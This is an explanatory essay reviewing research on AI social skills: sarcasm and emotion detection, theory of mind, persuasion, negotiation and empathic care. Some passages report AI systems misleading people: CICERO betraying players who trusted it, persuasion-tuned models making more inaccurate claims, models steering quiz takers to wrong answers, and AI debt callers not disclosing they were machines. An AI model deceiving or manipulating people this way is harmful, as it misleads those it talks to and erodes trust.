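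Frey and Osborne expected LLMs to affect writers and designers much as satellite navigation affected drivers, by letting people with little knowledge of a city drive for Uber. The number of drivers did not fall, but their hourly earnings dropped by about 10% in cities that Uber entered. There is an early sign that work requiring social skills could go the same way. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer service agents by 14%, and novices and less skilled agents gained most. Orrell, who describes what appears to be the same research, says the software helped largely by guiding them through conversations with frustrated callers. If software can give a beginner much of what an experienced agent knows about calming people down, employers have less reason to pay extra for experience.

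## Reading sarcasm, feelings and intentions

In 2017, McKinsey's analysts rated machines below people at sensing emotion. As examples, they wrote that machines could not tell why a customer was upset and that sarcasm and irony "pass them by". These are claims about performance, so a researcher can test them by showing a person and a machine the same remark, asking each what the speaker meant, and counting the right answers. However, it has often been hard to establish which answers are right.

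Doubts that computers could detect sarcasm were already common in June 2014, when the US Secret Service invited bids for software to monitor Twitter. Pacific Standard's *Can We Really Detect Sarcasm With a Machine?* counted 22 requirements, including the "ability to detect sarcasm and false positives". HeraldNet's *Secret Service seeks sarcasm-spotting software* responded, "Yeah, good luck with that". Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected the project to fail because, in his view, computers can't grasp the nuances of language. In BBC's *US Secret Service seeks Twitter sarcasm detector*, a spokesman for the agency said, "We aren't looking solely to detect sarcasm." According to The Washington Times (2014), privacy groups worried instead that agents would twist people's words into something they never meant.

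Agents had already misread a joke without any software. In 2012, according to HeraldNet, officers at Los Angeles airport detained an Irish man and his British companion because he had tweeted that he planned to "destroy America", meaning that he planned to party there. A fair test of sarcasm software therefore has to compare it with people reading the same posts.

Freethink's *The subtle art of language* uses an example of irony to support a much bigger claim, that artificial general intelligence might be impossible. A drunk lead actor ruins a Broadway show, and someone says the performance displayed "peak professionalism and wit". The average person understands at once that the speaker means the opposite, but this is an easy case because the listener knows the actor was drunk.

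### Why counting words fails

Simple sentiment software estimates whether a text is favourable or hostile, using a list of words, each with a score. One tweet thanks a writer for "being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings! You did not disappoint!" A basic program might process it like this.

1. It finds "thank" and "entertaining" in its list and adds one point for each.
2. It finds "disappoint", which is worth minus one.
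3. It finds "not" in front of "disappoint", so it reverses the sign and adds a point instead.
4. The total is plus three, so it classes the tweet as praise.

The person who posted the tweet was furious because, at the signing, the writer had accused them in front of a large audience of lying about having to fly to Singapore straight afterward. The program had scored every word correctly, and a more gushing tweet would have scored even higher.

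Ellen Riloff and colleagues (2013) responded by searching for a positive verb next to a negative situation, as in "I love being ignored". That works if the tweet mentions the negative situation. The Edinburgh tweet doesn't, so this method would miss it too. A stranger might suspect sarcasm because the praise is so lavish, but only somebody who knew what had happened at the signing could be sure.

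### Who decides what is sarcastic?

A program that learns to detect sarcasm needs thousands of labelled examples, and hashtags are the easiest labels to collect. From about 2010, researchers collected tweets marked #sarcasm, removed the hashtag and trained programs to tell these tweets from others. The organisers of a 2020 contest still did this for their Twitter data. *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* explains that they took their sincere examples from tweets with hashtags that name a feeling, such as #happy or #lucky. Most sincere tweets have no such hashtag, so a program could do well in the contest but poorly on ordinary tweets.

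Hashtags can also mislabel tweets. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) gives the example "I wish there was a #sarcasm font", which is sincere. *Automatic Sarcasm Detection* (2016) describes a different problem with #not. Removing the hashtag from "Lovely weather #not" leaves a sincere sentence labelled "sarcastic", because the hashtag was the only sarcastic part. People may also add #sarcasm precisely when they think readers would otherwise miss it.

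The alternative is to have outside readers label the tweets, but they don't know what the writer intended. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) compared the two methods on an older collection and found that readers had judged 58% of the tweets with sarcasm hashtags not to be sarcastic. They therefore asked Twitter users for one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, and had them explain why the first was sarcastic and rewrite it sincerely. The Edinburgh tweet comes from this collection, so we know what its author meant.

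Oprea and Magdy then showed part of the collection to other people, three to a tweet, and took the majority view. Of 87 tweets that their authors meant sarcastically, the readers caught 61. They also flagged 50 sincere ones. Researchers usually sum up such results in an F-score,

*F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged tweets that really were sarcastic (here 55%) and *R* is the share of sarcastic tweets that the readers caught (70%). That gives people an F-score of 0.616.

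The best program scored 0.364. It caught 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but more than three quarters of the tweets it flagged were sincere. A program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.32. The same program had scored 0.874 on one of the older collections with hashtag labels. It had apparently learned what tweets with a sarcasm hashtag look like, which is of little use for detecting sarcasm in general.

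The human score matters just as much for judging the impossibility claim. Strangers who see only the tweet miss nearly a third of the sarcasm, and they often disagree with one another. Pairs of readers scored between 0.36 and 0.39 for agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A machine might do somewhat better than these readers, but no person or machine can recognize sarcasm from a tweet that contains no evidence of it.

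### From classifiers to LLMs

Machines were making progress when McKinsey published its remark. In 2017 a team at the MIT Media Lab used 1.2 billion tweets containing emoji to train a program called DeepMoji to predict which emoji went with a sentence. This training helped it beat earlier programs on sarcasm benchmarks, according to TechRadar's *Emoji is being used to teach computers sarcasm*. The following year, the best program on a human-checked collection of ironic tweets reached an F-score of 0.705.

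The first LLMs did not improve on this. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven of them on six collections, and they did worse than smaller programs trained specifically to detect sarcasm. The comparison was not quite even, because programs trained on a collection also learn the quirks of its labels. An LLM without that training has no way to detect, for example, that the researchers took their sincere tweets from people who had written #lucky.

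*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) tested whether GPT models could detect sarcasm in political comments from Reddit, a discussion site. Without special training, GPT-3 and some versions of GPT-3.5 did worse than a program that always gives the same answer, while GPT-4 got about 70% right. After training on labelled examples, even a small version of GPT-3 reached 78%.

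Harder questions produced worse results. *Sarc7* (2025) asked models to sort sarcasm into seven types, and none, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, scored above 0.37. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) asked seven LLMs to name the feeling behind an indirect remark, choosing from eight basic emotions. In one scenario, a programmer accidentally wipes out most of a team's work for the day, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." The best model matched the human answers 25% of the time, compared with a human figure of 54%, based on majority agreement among the annotators.

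The models did poorly, but the official answers are doubtful too. Three trained annotators labelled each scenario, and all three agreed on only 14% of them. They did agree that the teammate was sad. In another scenario, a person whose sibling keeps skipping their turn to cook says, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me". One annotator chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy. The official answer is sadness, so a model that chose anger would be marked wrong, even though many people would find that answer reasonable.

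The most recent results are much better, at least for the strongest models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (*PILAPS*, November 2026) tested eight LLMs on dialogue from the American sitcom The Big Bang Theory and the Chinese sitcom My Own Swordsman. In the irony questions, the models had to choose what a character meant from a list of interpretations.

| Irony in sitcom dialogue | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
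| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 95% |
| Native speakers | 85% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 20% |

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the average native speaker in both languages. That average came from only ten speakers per language, and the scripts may have been in Gemini's training data, although the researchers changed the characters' names and condensed the scenes. But they also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, so the models might have scored higher with it fully on. The researchers did not test the stronger models Google has since released.

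The weaker models often failed in the way McKinsey described. On the Chinese irony questions, 76% of the models' wrong answers were literal readings of the remark, compared with 15% of people's wrong answers. The Chinese model Qwen3-32B did far better in Chinese than in English, while the American Llama-3.3-70B did better in English. This suggests that the failures depend on what a model has read rather than on its being a machine.

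Other varieties of English are a problem for the same reason. *The Register Gap* (2026) notes that Nigerians can signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, a signal that benchmarks built from American or British posts don't cover. Most of these tests also leave out tone of voice. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that programs combining several channels, such as text and sound, consistently beat programs limited to one.

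"Pass them by" is therefore false of the best LLMs when they read a conversation with enough context. It still fairly describes many small models, which matters because companies like to use them where computing power is limited.

### Feelings in words and faces

McKinsey's other example, the upset customer, requires a machine to work out why someone feels as they do. In 2025, six LLMs outscored people on emotional-intelligence tests, and some of the questions required this skill. The models included GPT-4, OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, so even models that are now old beat the average person.

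The models may have seen the tests, or discussions of them, during training, but the second half of the study makes it less likely that this fully explains their results. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* reports that GPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, which 467 people then took. The new tests were about as difficult and as reliable as the originals, and people found them equally clear and realistic. GPT-4 couldn't have written them by remembering answers, since each new scenario needed a defensible right answer and several plausible wrong ones.

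But the scenarios include everything a reader needs, and real customers leave things out. The tests also come from Australia and Switzerland, and the researchers warn that an emotionally intelligent response in one culture may be inappropriate in another.

AI's ability to read emotions in faces is harder to assess because fewer scores have been published. In the PAGE test, people look at 35 faces and choose the right emotion for each from six options. *Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli* reports that the test's developers made the faces with the image generator DALL-E 2, and that the faces express 20 emotions and vary in age and ethnicity. A sample of 1,010 Americans averaged 23.7 correct answers, or 68%. Deming, whose colleagues built the test, wrote in 2026 that AI models are "pretty good at it" and that AI already beats people at reading emotions in faces.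 He gave no figures in that summary, so it is unclear how far ahead the models are or which models he meant.

The way the developers chose the right answers also limits what a high score can show. They asked DALL-E for a picture of, say, an amused man, then had at least 100 people choose the emotion that best described it from a list of 25. They kept the picture only if more people chose "amusement" than any other emotion. The right answer is therefore the most popular one, and the people pictured aren't real, so they had no feelings to identify. A machine could get a perfect score by predicting what most people would say about a face, even if it couldn't tell a real smile from a polite one.

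Among people, at least, the test measures something useful. When its developers randomly assigned managers to several teams in turn, those with higher PAGE scores added more to their teams' results. But software with a high score would not necessarily make a good manager. Deming considers recognising emotions necessary for teamwork but far from sufficient, and remarks that the serial killer Ted Bundy would have done well on the test.

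### False beliefs and glass drawers

To read someone's intentions, you often have to know what they believe, including what they believe wrongly. Psychologists test this with false-belief stories, such as one in which Anna's brother moves her keys from the table to a drawer while she is out. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave LLMs 40 tasks of this kind. In the version he published in 2024, a model had to get eight stories right to solve a task: one with a false belief, three similar ones in which the character knows the truth, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Chun and colleagues give his result as 95%, but the published figure is 75%.

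Tomer Ullman, also a psychologist, had objected in 2023 that trivial changes to such stories made LLMs fail. In one change, he made the container transparent. If Anna's drawer were glass, she would see the keys and go straight to it. A model that still predicts she will look on the table has probably matched the story to similar ones and missed the detail that changes the answer. Ullman argued that a few failures like this should count for more than a high average score, because a system that understood beliefs would not fail this way.

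The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ullman's failures came from GPT-3.5, the generation before GPT-4, and Kosinski's stricter scoring was designed to catch models that ignore what the character can see or has been told. Still, GPT-4 failed a quarter of the tasks. A single absurd answer is informative about whether a model reasons about beliefs the way people do, but the average is more useful for judging whether it will usually predict correctly what a colleague expects, and people get trick questions wrong too.

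James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could work out that the speaker didn't know, but tended not to commit to that conclusion. They also suggested that Llama 2 had done better than people on faux pas only because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story.

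All these models are from 2022 or 2023. Their results refute the claim that no machine could pass a theory-of-mind test, but they are a poor guide to how often current models fail on altered stories.

### Watching, predicting and asking

In written tests, someone has already chosen which details to include in the story. LLMs have done worse when they had to infer things from behaviour. Deming gives several examples to support his view that social skill will stay valuable.

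In the classic version of the food-truck task, a student leaves a building and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to look round a corner, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for a third truck, a Mexican one, that hadn't come that day. They have to work this out by asking why anyone would take that route, because he never went to a Mexican truck. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and even ten-month-old babies do a simple form of it. Junqi Wang and colleagues (2024) gave people and GPT models such tasks, and Deming says that GPT-4 "falls apart" on them.

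A harder version reverses the roles. The player has to move in a way that lets an observer guess the player's goal, perhaps by taking one step in a direction that would otherwise make no sense. People chose the subtle signal, but GPT-4 almost never did. These are real failures, though they may partly reflect how badly early LLMs handled space and maps. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its result doesn't show how a 2026 model would do.

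*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 predicted that people choosing between gambles would pick the option with the best average payoff far more often than they actually do. People might turn down a good bet for fear of losing, or take a bad one for the chance of a big win.

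However, people also mistakenly tend to assume that others act rationally, so when Liu and colleagues compared what LLMs and people inferred from someone else's choices, the inferences were very similar. The models had learned how people expect others to behave rather than how they do behave. This makes the models bad at predicting what gamblers will do, but it is weak evidence that people read each other better.

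The finding most relevant to McKinsey's upset customer is that LLMs check their understanding less often than people do. People constantly make these checks in conversation, for example by asking "Did you mean the sales report?" Linguists call this grounding. Omar Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in a study with Microsoft, examined logs of conversations between people and LLMs. The LLMs started a clarification a third as often as people did and made follow-up requests a sixteenth as often.

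A customer who writes "this is the third time" hasn't said what happened the first two times, and a good agent would ask. An LLM that picks the right cause from four options on a test may still guess when it should ask. In that sense, the second half of McKinsey's claim has held up better than the first. But guessing may be a habit. Developers tune LLMs on people's preferences between answers to a single message, and a complete answer probably looks more helpful than a question. If so, developers could reduce the problem by rewarding models for how the whole conversation turns out. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether any developer has done this.

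### Predicting a stranger's next message

The benchmark *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer than most of these tests to judging what people think and feel in everyday life, because models must predict how real people will react. It uses 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A model reads the original post and one reply, then predicts what the poster will believe, feel and intend in their next message, choosing from four options each time.

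The researchers tested 15 LLM versions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on all three types of question. Three computer science students answered a sample of 40 questions of each type.

| What to predict | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of the three students | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 83% | 70% | 85% |
| Emotion | 59% | 60% | 65% |
| Intent | 80.5% | 72.5% | 85% |

The same student had the top score on all three, ahead of every model. But each of the 40 questions is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the student's lead was less than one question on belief and less than two on intent. Another student scored only 50% on belief. The benchmark therefore can't show that people as a group are better at this, and on belief and intent the model scored well above the average student.

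Emotion was the hardest question for every model and, on average, for the students. The second-best model got 49%, and two small models did slightly worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Part of the difficulty comes from the correct answers, which Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from the poster's reply. When the students later read those replies, any two of them chose the same emotion only 70 to 75% of the time. A forecaster who gets 65% without seeing the reply is already close to that level, so there may be little room to improve. Developers have since released stronger models than Sonnet 4.6, but Zamani and colleagues have not reported scores for them.

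## Persuasion and negotiation

The labour forecasts treated persuasion and negotiation as human skills, but none of the forecasters said a machine could never do either. Autor and colleagues said only that few programs in 2003 could argue persuasively, and Frey and Osborne expected the two skills to protect jobs for a decade or two.

In 2023 Frey and Osborne narrowed the claim to persuasion in person. LLMs have no bodies, they wrote, so people who can "make their presence felt in a room" and convince others will thrive. They pointed out that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), a study of debt collection by the economists Choi, Huang and colleagues, suggested that talking people into doing something costly "may remain an important area of comparative advantage for humans". Researchers can test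 all of these claims by checking whether people change their minds, sign, donate or pay.

### Project Debater and CICERO

In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued before an audience in San Francisco that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, and both sides had fifteen minutes to prepare. The program searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments its developers had stored in advance, and arranged the material into a speech. It also listened to Natarajan for points to rebut.

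Before the 2019 debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the machine's side and 13% with Natarajan's. Afterward the figures were 62% and 30%. Natarajan won because the winner was whoever changed more minds. This rule put the machine at a disadvantage, with few people left to win over. The machine lost even though more of the audience said they had learned from it than from Natarajan.

Early negotiating programs learned directly from records of people bargaining. By 2018, according to *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), researchers had begun to separate deciding what to do from deciding what to say. Meta's CICERO (2022) used this separation to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe. Before each turn, the players make private, non-binding deals, then reveal their moves at once.

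1. A model trained on human games looks at the board and the conversation so far, and predicts what each player will probably do.
2. A planning program looks for better moves. It gives each move a probability proportional to *p* × *e*^(*v*/*λ*), where *p* is the chance that a person would choose the move, *v* is how well it should turn out, and *λ* sets how closely the planner sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth one point more. With *λ* at 1, the planner gives B a 40% chance. With *λ* at 0.5, it gives B 65%.
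3. The planner settles on a move for CICERO and a move that it wants the other player to make.
4. A language model writes several messages that fit this plan, such as a request for help with an attack.
5. Other programs throw out messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would weaken CICERO's position.

CICERO's planner had to account for human habits, or it would have predicted that its allies would play like machines. CICERO's messages matched its plan when it sent them, but it could later change the plan and attack a player who had trusted it.

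CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. But it may have won by moving its pieces well, not by persuading anyone. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games to find out. Their paper, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), concluded that CICERO was a better strategist than its human opponents but had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

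### The first experiments with chatbots

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion because people who believe them have usually heard the objections. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of typed conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group, and the effect was still there two months later. This refutes the idea that a machine can't change a firmly held belief, but the experiment had no human persuaders, so it doesn't show that a machine does so better than a person.

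Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either GPT-4 or another person. Some of the debaters, human and machine, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that its opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without them, its lead was too small to rule out chance.

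The human debaters in that experiment had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues therefore offered their human persuaders money for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with a reward for correct answers, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them over chat to choose a particular answer. On some questions, the persuader had to argue for a wrong answer.

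| Who was arguing | Correct answers when arguing for the right one | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid person | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so Claude was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading quiz takers. Its lead started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently resisted one of Claude's false arguments, the share of its advice they followed fell from 73% to 61%. There was no such drop after they resisted a human's false argument. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than the human persuaders at misleading quiz takers but had no significant overall lead.

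*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. LLMs did better in conversations than in single messages. The models it covered, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment so far, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. Each model received one of eight instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that depend more on social skill did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case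 in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening without judgment.

Information about the listener added less than half a point of persuasion on average, which makes it doubtful that personal data explain much of GPT-4's success in the debates. Having the model write at least a dozen replies at each turn, then sending the one that a second model trained on earlier conversations rated most persuasive, worked better. This added 2.3 points for the open-source models and increased the number of factual claims they made. Across all the conditions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

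Making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining everything that made models persuasive would move opinions by 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, about twice the usual share. The false claims seem to be a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it said more that was false but was no more persuasive. A chatbot can also change minds while being accurate, since a professional fact-checker found almost no errors in a sample of claims from the conspiracy experiment.

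### Debaters, canvassers and donations

The researchers who ran the 2025 experiment concluded that if volume of information is what persuades, a chatbot should beat even the best human persuaders, because it can produce information almost instantly. Some of them soon tested this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading LLMs with four groups of people. Participants discussed a British political issue by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human.

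| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers gave the human experts favourable conditions. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which may be chance, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. None of the 275 people in the debating and public groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

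The same canvassing firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, so the researchers next asked its staff to raise money for that charity. After a conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised 6.6p more per person and Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3p more.

These results refute the forecasts' premise for typed persuasion between strangers. Autor and colleagues were right about the programs of 2003, but a forecast that persuasion would protect jobs until 2033 can no longer be based on the poor quality of machines' arguments.

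### Facts or social skill?

An LLM's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the LLMs write at human speed and length, the LLMs' lead over the coached debaters vanished. Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7.

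The forecasts were about whether a machine could do the persuading part of a job, and a campaign that wants votes can use any method that works. A defender of the forecasts could fairly say that persuading through volume is not what anyone meant by social intelligence. Volume explains the LLMs' lead over the debaters but not all their ability, because they still matched the debaters when slowed down.

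Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or good listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Social skill seems to matter less for changing a stranger's opinion by text than the forecasters assumed.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had LLMs ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an LLM raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the LLMs to argue from facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16 points. A mixture of methods, including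 emotional appeals and helping people plan when to act, worked best, raising it by 24 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

Other work also suggests that LLMs do more than recite facts. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), LLM-written charity appeals raised more than human ones and used more emotional and moral language. In the Save the Children experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although being convinced may have made their ratings more generous. However, *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites research in which LLMs appealed to logic more often than people did, while people preferred to express support and trust.

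Choosing what to say to a particular person is a social skill that researchers can test separately. In the second half of the PERSO benchmark, Zamani and colleagues showed models an opinion from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and asked which of two replies had changed the poster's mind. The best model, Qwen-3.5-397B, was right 76% of the time. Three students who tried 20 of the pairs scored 75%, 65% and 40%. Always picking the longer reply would have scored 65.5%, so length explains much of the models' success, though probably not all. The test covers judging replies but not writing them, and the students answered too few questions to show that the best model is better than the best person.

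### Outside the survey

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4, so the fading did not give humans the advantage. The effect on donations had also disappeared for both.

A more serious problem is that the participants were paid and had agreed to a long conversation, whereas few voters would read several 300-word messages from a stranger about public policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes two survey experiments in which persuading a voter by chatbot cost an estimated $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The traditional methods still reached more people. Chatbots' smaller reach limits how much they can influence an election, but human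 persuaders also have to get people's attention before they can change their minds.

Researchers have run some experiments during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. These figures measure changes in what people told researchers, not in how they voted.

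Speech is another gap in the evidence. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so a machine would lose most of its speed advantage on the telephone or in person. It would then probably be about as persuasive as a good debater, unless a human voice or presence adds something. It may not add much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. But nobody in these experiments was talking to their own doctor, and Frey and Osborne's claim about trust and personal presence remains largely untested.

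### Collecting debts by telephone

Choi and colleagues studied real debt collection calls at a Chinese lender that assigned overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers and larger ones to people. They compared debts just below the limit with debts just above it. The AI collected less than the human callers, and the gap was 9% of the overdue amount after a month and 5% after a year.

In a randomised experiment at the same company, AI callers handled some larger debts for five days before human callers took over. The human callers closed most of the resulting gap in repayments within days, but a small gap remained almost a year later. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI that they would pay, and they were also less likely to keep the promises they made to it. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to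 a machine, in which case better conversation would not entirely solve the problem. But the company was still upgrading its callers' speech recognition in 2021, before LLM chatbots were in wide use, so the study can't show how well a current system would do.

Two other field experiments at a loan collection firm had more favourable results. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than employees when instructed to be pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions were reversed, the AI did worse than employees because it still followed them. The AI displayed the required emotions more accurately than employees did, which is close to the emotional output that McKinsey had not expected until about 2048, but managers still had to choose the right emotion.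 The AI callers also did not disclose that they were machines. Choi and colleagues describe an earlier sales experiment in which disclosing this at the start of the call cut an AI's success rate by 80%.

### Bargaining

Claims that computers cannot negotiate have held up better than claims that they cannot persuade. A negotiator has to find out what the other side wants, reveal as little as possible and refuse offers when better ones are possible, all of which may be difficult for a model tuned to be helpful.

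In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs information about what their negotiating partners valued. The models understood the information and often responded to it in their offers, but did not reliably get better deals. They conceded things the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but did not make the agreements more efficient.

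Comparisons with people show similar weaknesses. In the trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), LLMs bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small OpenAI models playing the seller revealed the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. Human negotiators used active listening and sympathetic questions as their main strategy 30% of the time, while every model did so less than 5% of the time. The forecasters would recognise this as a social skill. However, these were small models, and none of the three studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

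People may also resist bargaining with a machine. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some will give up money to avoid it. In the paper's own experiment with 267 people, a handbook left participants feeling more capable of negotiating with a boss than either of two AI coaches, although one of the coaches reduced fear the most.

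Companies can still use machines that bargain less well than an expert. According to Frey and Osborne, Amazon keeps human account managers for brands such as Nestlé and uses AI on smaller contracts that might otherwise not be worth anyone's time. A separate program can also handle the strategy, as a planner did in CICERO. A company could have such a program set the price limits and decide when to concede, and use the LLM only for the conversation.

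## Empathy in replies to people in distress

Weizenbaum claimed that helping anyone requires shared experience, and the results of the therapy trials contradicted him. The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern have since made a more careful argument, and the psychologist Anat Perry has made another. All four accept that AI can become good at recognising what people feel.

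### An obstacle in principle

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argued that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". The argument that it is impossible concerns medical care.

1. A doctor or nurse shows empathy by imagining how a particular moment, such as receiving a cancer diagnosis, feels to this patient. The clinician's own emotions respond to the patient's and guide the imagining.
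2. This has three medical benefits. Patients reveal more, follow treatment better and cope better with bad news. For example, someone who mentions a recurring headache anxiously may wait to see whether the doctor notices the anxiety before saying more.
3. All three benefits depend on the patient sensing, in real time, that the clinician is paying attention and is worried for them.
4. AI can represent emotions and draw inferences from other cases, but it has no emotions to guide its attention and no motive to help.
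5. So if AI does pick out what matters to a patient, it does so only by accident, and relying on it puts vulnerable people at risk.

The argument does not rest on consciousness. Montemayor and colleagues write that the giver of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning private sensations such as what sadness feels like. The medical benefits require only that the patient feel understood. Step 3 is therefore a claim about performance, which researchers can test by asking patients whether a machine made them feel understood and then checking whether they take their medicine.

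Step 5 is the weakest. A philosopher may call a good result accidental if it does not come from the agent's own aims, however reliably it occurs. A smoke alarm does not aim to save anyone, but it isn't luck when it goes off in a fire. Montemayor and colleagues switch from this sense of "accidental" to the ordinary one when they conclude that depending on AI means "too much luck and risk". To support that conclusion, they would need evidence that AI goes wrong more often than a tired doctor.

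*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 protocol for a research review, objects to the first step instead. It points out that health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do. This is a fair point about usage, but changing the definition can't show whether patients also need someone to feel with them.

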